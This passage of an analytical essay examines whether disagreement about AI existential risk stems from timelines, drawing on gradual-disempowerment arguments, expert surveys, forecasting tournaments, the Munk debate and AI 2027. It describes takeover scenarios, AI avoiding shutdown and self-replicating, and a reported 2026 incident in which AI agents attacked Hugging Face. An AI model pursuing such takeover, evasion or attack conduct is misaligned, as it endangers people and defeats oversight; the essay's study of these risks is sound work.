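The remaining disagreement is about where strong AGI would come from. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think AI companies will probably create it within a decade, and that progress will speed up dramatically when AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think a system has to learn from contact with the real world, which limits how fast it can improve, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

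This exchange supports Cotra's diagnosis, at least for Narayanan and Kapoor, because evidence about the speed of AI progress would change their minds. They accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed, and they have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Cotra's explanation works less well for some other optimists. Belrose and Pope put the risk at 1% because they think developers can shape an AI's motives, and they could keep that estimate even if AI produced 300 years of progress in a year. On the other side, Yudkowsky and Soares think misaligned AI would kill everyone whether the takeoff was fast or slow. Cotra presents her claim as a suspicion and doesn't cite a survey. A simple test would be to ask sceptics whether they would become worried if a fast takeoff were certain, which would show whether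 their scepticism depends on speed.

It is also misleading to describe the belief that there will be no takeoff as a belief about timelines. Someone who thinks AI will never make research more than 25% faster is making a claim about how much intelligence can achieve, as Chollet does, and changing the predicted date of a transformation would not resolve her disagreement with Cotra.

### Whether a slow takeoff would be safe

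If a slow takeoff gives people more than one attempt at alignment, as Collier argues, it should make a sudden AI takeover less likely. Some people go further and treat the lack of a rapid takeoff as evidence that the warnings were wrong, as White House AI adviser David Sacks did in 2025. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose power even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system tried to take over.

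They start by asking why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions need people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more than most people realise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They describe how AI could remove that need from a state:

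1. AI does most of the work, so the government gets its money from taxes on AI profits rather than on wages.
2. The government has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Some states that live on oil revenue already behave this way.
3. AI takes over much of the work of police and soldiers, who can currently refuse to follow orders. Surveillance also makes protests easier to prevent.
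4. People may still vote, but they have lost most other ways to make the government respond to them.

People could lose influence over the economy in a similar way. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and most people can spend money because somebody pays them to work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people control 90 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and people control 150. They are richer than before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 15%, so companies have much less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and warn that economic growth could hide it. It would become *absolute* if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and other necessities until people struggled to survive.

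Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed AI businesses and paid everyone an income, people would depend completely on a state that no longer depended on them. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not be enough either, because every owner might reasonably want to replace workers. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't.

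Narayanan and Kapoor think people keep control during the slow spread of AI, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control through that spread, by making many separate decisions that each seem sensible. This couldn't happen if everybody followed the advice in the Asterisk article not to let AI make important decisions, but they might stop following it when it became expensive.

The argument has several serious critics. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts this kind of catastrophe at about a tenth as likely as one from misalignment or from a small group seizing extreme power. It argues that letting aligned AI make decisions could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. It also argues that society could respond to problems as they emerge. A commenter on the online post of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and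 why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues of AI gods.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the question about shareholders by citing England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for extinction. The question about elections is harder for them to answer, because voters would keep a powerful tool until quite late in the process and would have an overwhelming reason to use it.

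In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička develops this objection, arguing that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people respond to what they believe is coming. A bank can fail because its customers think it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could start mass movements or conflicts long before AI was able to take control. He calls such a sudden social break a *social singularity*.

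Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Still, he is right that they give resistance little chance of success. His own scenario isn't necessarily reassuring either, since a violent conflict over AI could itself be a catastrophe.

In a comment about Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said he could change his mind depending on whether problems of cooperation get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. He isn't certain which will happen, and nobody has good evidence yet. If several states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it or find cleverer ways to threaten each other.

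"Gradual" disempowerment could also happen quickly. In his essay, Mowshowitz compares it to a slow takeoff, which might last only a few years. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 40% chance that people will cede control in this way, with fatal results, between 2030 and 2040.

So a slow takeoff changes the danger more than it removes it. It reduces the risk that a misaligned AI will defeat everyone before they can react, but leaves time for people to give up control voluntarily. Weak AI would be much more reassuring than slow progress toward powerful AI, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on machines outcompeting people at almost everything. The argument does not apply if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will still be better at many jobs.

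### Three meanings of "timelines"

Cotra can call the dispute one about timelines only because "timelines" covers at least three quantities: when AGI will arrive, how long it will then take to reach superintelligence, and how long AI will take to widely affect the economy and daily life. Forecasters can give very different answers to each.

| | Authors of *AI 2027* | Scott Alexander | Narayanan and Kapoor |
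|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrival of AGI** | Medians of 2030 to 2035 for strong AGI | Median of 2034 | Strong AGI is beyond the foreseeable future |
| **From AGI to superintelligence** | Fast, because AI automates AI research | Median of ten years | They reject the usual concept |
| **Wide effect** | AI transforms the world within about a decade | Median of ten years from AGI until AI does half of knowledge work | Decades |

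Alexander's definition of superintelligence, AI that can advance technology by a century in one year, corresponds to 100 on Cotra's scale. But none of the three quantities gives the date when AI becomes dangerous. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner suggests naming more specific thresholds, such as AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. That threshold matters a great deal if Richards and colleagues are right that a superintelligence would have to keep people alive for as long as it depended on them. *Timelines to what?* proposes that forecasters instead estimate when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which could be well before any of these milestones.

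The three quantities also affect each other. Cotra notes that anyone who expects a slow takeoff should probably also expect fully automated science to arrive later. She adds that people with the very shortest timelines tend to use a less demanding definition of AGI, which makes their takeoff look longer. Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2036. One would call the AI he expects in 2028 AGI, so he predicts an eight-year takeoff. The other would use the term only for the AI she expects in 2034, so she predicts a two-year takeoff. They appear to disagree about both timelines and takeoff speed, but they might agree about what AI will be able to do in every year.

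## What surveys and structured debates show about dates and danger

Cotra suspects that most people who don't fear AI expect its effects to come slowly. To check this, a researcher would have to ask the same people when they expect advanced AI and how dangerous they think it is, then compare the answers. Some surveys, such as Etzioni's in 2016, ask only one of these questions. Others ask both but publish a typical answer to each, which doesn't show whether the people who gave early dates also gave high risks.

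### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In the first survey, it presented Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable machine could do great harm if people gave it slightly the wrong goal. Seventy per cent of respondents agreed that the argument describes a real problem that is at least moderately important, but 63% rated work on it now as less valuable than work on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% held both views.

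Those researchers sound like Ng, who conceded in his interview that the danger might be real one day but saw no use in working on it yet. Their typical date for very advanced AI was 2061, so they may well have answered as they did because they thought it was far off. But someone who expected it in 2030 could have given the same two answers if, like Littman, she thought it was too early to know what to protect against.

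In later rounds, AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The dates in the table are for *high-level machine intelligence*, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest round.

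| Survey | Year by which such AI is 50% likely | Median risk of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

Estimates of the date and the risk did not track each other closely. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved forward by 12 years, the largest shift in the series, but the median risk stayed the same. A year later, the date moved by only five years and the median risk doubled.

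The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median that far. The mean rose only from 16.2%, the 2023 figure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3%. The question also has no deadline, so an earlier arrival of advanced AI doesn't automatically raise the answer, as it would if the question asked about the risk by 2040. Each round drew on a different set of researchers, so some of the change may only reflect who replied.

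AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the hacking incidents of 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. When it combined three versions of the question about catastrophe, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers.

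The dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the AI Impacts survey, the 50% date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when it would be possible to automate every occupation. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they aren't. The 56-year gap is almost three times as large as the change in the task forecast since 2016.

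The danger question may have a similar problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected that many questions in the 2023 survey were written from the perspective of people who worry about existential risk. A researcher who had never thought about extinction might answer 5% only because she was asked and zero seemed overconfident. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much lower the answers would have been with neutral wording, and it's hard to explain the large share of researchers who gave 25% or more this way.

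Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the dates too early. The attendees of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University are a more extreme example. Before the event, they answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their average answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI risk than most, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes.

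Some recent studies give alarming figures that are about neither AGI nor extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts in late 2025. They estimated that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But "catastrophic" included financial losses of over $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so someone could accept all these estimates and still think superintelligence is impossible.

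*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher might hold this policy preference because she expects superintelligence next year, because she thinks it would be deadly whenever it came, or because she worries about jobs.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

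From June to October 2022, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers made forecasts, debated them in teams and competed for prizes. The researchers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would lead both groups to the same answers.

AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the danger from AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the population within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

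The two groups often agreed about AI in the near future. One exception was when AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts predicted 2030 and the superforecasters predicted 2035. AI did it in 2025, so both groups were too late, but the superforecasters were further off, which is a reason to trust their AI timelines less. But a five-year difference about one milestone can hardly explain an eightfold difference between the groups' estimates of extinction risk by 2100.

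Critics on both sides blamed the debate itself. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and couldn't absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. A participant who commented on Astral Codex Ten complained instead that most of the worried participants understood machine learning only superficially, and also thought the tournament wasn't designed to examine particular disagreements in depth.

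### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's next project, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The journal Risk Analysis published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

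The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and questioned visiting experts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
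| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Rosenberg and colleagues used an unusually narrow definition of an existential catastrophe. It covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A future in which AI ruled over billions of comfortable people would not count, although it would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% may therefore be low partly because of the definition. But they were also far less worried than the other group about AI killing most people, so the definition can't explain the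 whole disagreement.

The concerned group's forecast changed only slightly over eight weeks of debate, and the sceptics' arguments weren't the main reason. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

Lack of understanding doesn't explain all scepticism about existential risk. The sceptics Rosenberg and colleagues studied had spent weeks on the arguments and could summarise them well, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas of that kind. This doesn't show that reading about the subject makes people worried, because people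 who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

Field's survey also offers an explanation that has little to do with dates. The experts fell into two clusters: one saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent they can't. Yet 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who aren't very worried still think somebody should study the problem.

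### How much of the disagreement is about timing

Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics and the concerned group were about equally confident that it would exist by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. This is strong evidence against the idea that people dismiss the danger only because they think advanced AI is a long way off.

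The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen after it arrived. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to be the main force shaping the future, dominating people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. The sceptics' median was more than 400 years later than the concerned group's, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay:

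- The last 5% of tasks might include many of the most important ones, and people would still have to do them. Driverless cars had met the same difficulty.
- Power over the physical world requires robots, which improve more slowly than software.
- AI might run out of useful training data, especially if it learned mostly from text.
- People might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance, compared with 4% in the other group.

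This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people adopt technology slowly, and gives some support to Cotra's suspicion that the dispute is really about speed. One sceptic said his view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". However, the question about when AI will displace humans is also about control. Someone who thinks people will keep control of superintelligent machines should give a late date, or none, even if she expects the machines next year.

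A rough calculation suggests that timing could explain only part of the disagreement about risk. Suppose both groups thought AI that had displaced humans would have a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and disagreed only about when displacement would happen. If the chance of displacement were the same every year, a median date of 2045 would mean about a 91% chance of displacement by 2100 and a 23% risk of catastrophe, close to the concerned group's actual estimate of 20%. A median of 2450 would mean about a 12% chance of displacement by 2100 and a 3% risk of catastrophe, about 25 times the sceptics' actual estimate of 0.12%.

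Timing alone could reduce a shared 25% to 0.12% only if the sceptics gave displacement by 2100 a chance of less than half a per cent. Some of them may have thought an early date was that unlikely, but it seems more probable that they also thought such AI would be much less dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues' analysis supports this. They list the time until AI far surpasses humans as one of four main sources of disagreement, along with how often AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

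### The question about the next thousand years

The most widely reported result is that the two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in that time. This does not necessarily mean that both groups expect the same disaster and disagree only about when it will happen.

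The result doesn't show this, because the thousand-year question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period. Besides extinction, it included AI causing the population to fall by half or average well-being to fall below 4 on a 10-point scale. A world in which everybody survives but most people are miserable would count. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about this wider set of harms over shorter periods, so we can look at the two changes separately.

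| Chance of at least one of the wider harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.

With the deadline still at 2100, counting the wider harms reduces the ratio between the two groups from more than 160 to less than five. Extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it further, to about one and a third. By this measure, the wider definition accounts for most of the reduction. In percentage points, though, the gap grows from 20 to 27 when the definition widens, and shrinks to 10 only after the deadline is extended. Both changes matter, and the final figures alone don't show their separate effects.

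Timing does matter for the wider harms. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over centuries. One explanation is that the concerned group thinks that this century humanity will either lose control of AI or learn to keep it under control.

But the groups may have been worried about different harms, which would call for different precautions. For the period before 2100, the median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse, twice the concerned group's figure. The sceptics gave a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction, compared with the concerned group's 12%. If the sceptics had similar fears about later centuries, their 30% would mostly be about human cruelty or incompetence, and the concerned group's 40% would mostly be about machines with the wrong goals.

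### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the danger. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas and examined the most promising in more detail. A good crux had to be a question that would be answered by 2030 and was uncertain enough for the answer to teach people something.

The best question Rosenberg and colleagues found for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all outside the laboratory. To measure the question's value, they compared each sceptic with each concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities,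 their estimates would become 0.22% and 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If it didn't, their estimates would be about 0.2% and 19.4%.

The pair's combined forecast gave a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities. With the two outcomes weighted by that forecast, the expected gap between the pair was between 21 and 22 percentage points, only about 5% smaller than before. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR didn't find the abilities. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance of that finding.

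The sceptics said they wanted real-world evidence because they put little trust in theoretical arguments. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence of that kind, but it doesn't settle the question by itself, since an evaluator would have to conclude that AI had all three abilities. It would still be interesting to ask the same 11 people again.

Many of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed that somebody had found a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower her estimate from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic would not change hers. The sceptics were more interested in whether AI would do something dangerous, such as influence an election on its own. They also tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to perish, while the concerned group tended to think that many things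 would have to go right for it to survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that people can predict technology decades ahead, or that they know how a future event would change their minds. Some answers were also unstable. Concerned participants who spent ten minutes considering the possibility that AI would kill increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030 said such events would make them much more worried, but when they spent an hour on it, the median participant said the events would make them less worried.

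### Whether earlier dates go with greater fear

People who expect AI sooner might also fear it more, if only because there would be less time to prepare. At least one concerned participant reasoned this way when asked what would follow if METR found the dangerous abilities, starting from a risk of 35% and adding ten percentage points "for shorter timelines". Another thought the finding would shorten timelines but also make governments more likely to respond, and didn't know which effect would be larger.

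A question about economic growth provides the clearest evidence that the two don't always go together. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, which would probably require very advanced AI. The median estimate was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every member of the concerned group. The two groups therefore had very different timelines for AI's economic effects.

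But they didn't agree that such growth would be dangerous. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Those who would become more worried saw growth as a sign that AI was becoming very powerful, while those who would become less worried thought people must have found a way to control AI if it was making them so much richer. In the concerned group, six members said growth would lower their estimate and five said it would raise it.

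One sceptic responded similarly to a question about robots. This person thought there was a 75% chance that by 2030 a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, but their 1.1% estimate of the risk would have stayed the same whether or not the robot succeeded.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel of experts and superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a top professional in every job that is mainly non-physical. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that the panel would agree that AGI had arrived by then, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

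In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried than experts, yet in 2026 they gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than experts did. If worry depended mainly on dates, their date should have been much later. This is only a hint, because the people and the questions differed between 2022 and 2026. A better test would compare the panel's dates with its members' current estimates of the danger. According to insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked the panel that spring to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population.

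Median dates and median risk estimates don't show whether the people who expect AGI sooner are also more worried about it. Suppose three people expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and their risk estimates are, in some order, 5%, 10% and 20%. The medians are 2040 and 10% whether the person with the earliest date is the most worried or the least. Telling these cases apart requires the correlation between each person's date and their own risk estimate, which the headline results of the studies described here don't include.

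The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymised forecasts from its adversarial collaboration, which could be used for a first attempt at correlating timelines with risk estimates. But a correlation across all 22 participants would be misleading. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people only from the two extremes, which would make almost any difference between the groups look like a strong correlation. Calculating it separately within each group would avoid this, but 11 people are too few for a reliable answer.

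A larger study would also need to ask about conditional risk, meaning the risk if advanced AI is built. People who expect that AI sooner will tend to give a higher risk by any given date, even if they think it is no more dangerous than others do. The AI Impacts question avoids most of this problem, but respondents who think such AI may never exist will still give lower answers.

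## How changed timelines have been used in public argument

Etzioni's 2016 article, which used a survey about AI timelines as evidence about the danger of AI, was an early example of an argument that has since become common. When a forecast changes or a predicted date passes, some people on both sides of the debate conclude that AI has become more or less likely to destroy humanity. The date and the danger are sometimes connected, but the people making the argument rarely explain how.

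### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four scientists met in Toronto to debate the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. The motion didn't mention a date or a particular kind of AI. But Steven Byrnes, who supported Bengio and Tegmark's side, complained in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that all four speakers and the moderator kept returning to how soon advanced AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it.

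The speakers' positions, as they appear in Byrnes's post and in interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, were roughly these:

| | When could such AI arrive? | Would it threaten humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Perhaps very soon | Yes, by going rogue, by helping malicious people or by outcompeting everyone |
| Bengio | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Yes, through misuse or loss of control |
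| LeCun | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years, but not from language models | No, because engineers will make it safe or not build it |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | No, because AI has no desires and society is resilient |

LeCun was closer to his opponents than to his own partner, Mitchell, on when superhuman AI would arrive. He told The Hub that making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe, and he could have said the same if he had expected superhuman AI the following year. Mitchell's case depended much more on such AI being far off. She said she couldn't possibly know what AI would be like in 500 years, but she didn't expect it to become capable enough to replace people in the near future. Had she come to expect that, she would have lost much of her case, though she could still have argued that society's many layers of protection would absorb the shock.

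Tegmark called superhuman AI "very imminent" in reply to the suggestion that it was too early to regulate the industry, and the date is relevant to that question. His basic reason for fear was that people could lose control of any AI vastly smarter than they are, which he said had always been obvious to him. Bengio said that people needed to start work "whether it's three years or 30 years". But he also said that recent advances had changed his mind about the danger, and Byrnes thought Bengio came close on stage to conceding that AI was worth worrying about only if it would arrive within 20 years.

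Byrnes answers that concession with the example of a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, which nobody would object to calling an existential threat. The example works against someone who opposes the motion only because advanced AI is a long way off, but not against LeCun, who could reply that people can decide whether to build AI and have no such choice about a meteor.

The speakers also differed over whether to count the efforts people would make to prevent a disaster. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire safety. An observer might say that fires hardly ever spread through modern cities, but a fire chief thinks about the possibility constantly, which is one reason they so rarely do. Alexander likewise already assumes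 the safety work he expects in his 20% estimate.

Even a sympathetic listener could mix up the two questions. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Karl von Wendt summarised the speakers' views and gave Bengio's estimate of the existential risk as 10–50%. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the figure was a probability of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands he had asked for among researchers at a workshop. If superhuman AI, once built, carried a 20% existential risk, a 10–50% chance of building it would mean an overall risk of 2–10%.

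The audience supported the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, names LeCun and Mitchell the winners because of this three-point swing. But the voting system broke down on the night and people had to email their second vote, so the swing may only reflect who replied. The vote also couldn't show what the audience had concluded about either question, because a person who voted against the motion might have agreed with LeCun that advanced AI would be safe, or with Mitchell that it was too remote to matter.

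### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his post in full, under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks said that the pessimists had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening, as the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking each other, and different models became good at different things. He thought this was close to a best-case scenario, with five large American companies competing and none of them in control.

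Part of this argument is sound. Some well-known accounts of the danger did depend on a rapid takeoff, including Yudkowsky's old expectation that AI would leap from village idiot to Einstein. Competitors could hardly have kept catching up with a company whose AI was improving itself that fast. Anybody who feared only that scenario had some reason to be less worried in 2025 than in 2015. Competition also makes it harder for one company to gain total power, which is relevant to the bad outcome Sacks considered most likely, an alliance of corporate and state power.

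However, the evidence came too early to count for much against a future takeoff. *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published four months earlier, placed the takeoff in 2027, after AI had learned to automate programming. Suppose people who believed in a rapid takeoff had given it a 5% chance of starting by August 2025, and people who didn't had given it no chance. The lack of a takeoff by then would reduce the odds that the believers were right by only 5%. Someone who had given each group a 50% chance of being right should have lowered the believers' chance to about 49%.

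Even good evidence against a rapid takeoff would not have shown that AI was safe. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that control could be lost slowly. Tegmark had told The Hub that companies which keep human workers and managers will lose to companies that replace them with AI, and that armies and governments face the same pressure. Having five strong competitors makes that problem worse. Sacks also quoted a prediction that the future would contain a balance of power between many combinations of humans and AI. This is reassuring if the AI in each combination does what its humans want, but the pessimists' question about alignment was whether it would.

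The post's most relevant remark on that question came near the end, where Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in choosing their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check what they produced. If future systems stayed like that, misaligned AI would be a much smaller concern. But he was describing the models of 2025, and his observation has held up poorly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face the following July were given their final goal, but they chose a disturbing way to pursue it.

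Sacks hedged his claim, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that he couldn't guarantee the competition would last. Those caveats would have supported a more modest claim, that one prediction about speed had not come true so far. The post on Marginal Revolution came closer to that claim. Its author called the replies on X "rather unconvincing" and took GPT-5 as evidence against the most extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* replied that Google had come from nowhere to dominate an internet search industry that already seemed settled. That is a reason to doubt that the balance between AI companies will last, but it doesn't show whether any of their models would be dangerous.

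### The expert who "delayed" the end of humanity

*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI to automate programming and then uses each generation to develop the next. China steals some of its work. The company realises it may have lost control of one generation but carries on, largely because it is afraid of falling behind. In the darker of the two endings, AI comes to run much of the world, decides that people are in its way and kills them with a biological weapon.

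In January 2026, after Kokotajlo and his colleagues released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that he had changed his mind. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror reported that an expert had revealed "exactly how long is left" until humanity's end. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, responded to the articles with a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

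One error it identifies is statistical. The year 2027 had been the most likely single year for the breakthrough, not the median, which is the date by which it is 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 22% in 2027, 20% in 2028, and smaller chances in each of many later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is late in 2028, because only then do the chances add up to 50%. A newspaper that printed her most likely year one month and her median the next would report a delay of a year or more, even though her forecast hadn't changed.

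The Guardian compared the old most likely year with the new model's output when each setting was at its median value. The articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, but the model's website showed Eli Lifland's settings by default, and Lifland expects AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo does. The Guardian also implied that the group had been confident about 2027, which it never was.

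AI Futures Project has since listed Kokotajlo's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back to 2018. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table subtracts the change the group announced three months later.

| When he made the forecast | Median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
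| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the median moved later by about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, or by about three and a half years if the starting point is the middle of 2027. Either change is small compared with the one between 2018 and 2022, when his median moved four decades earlier.

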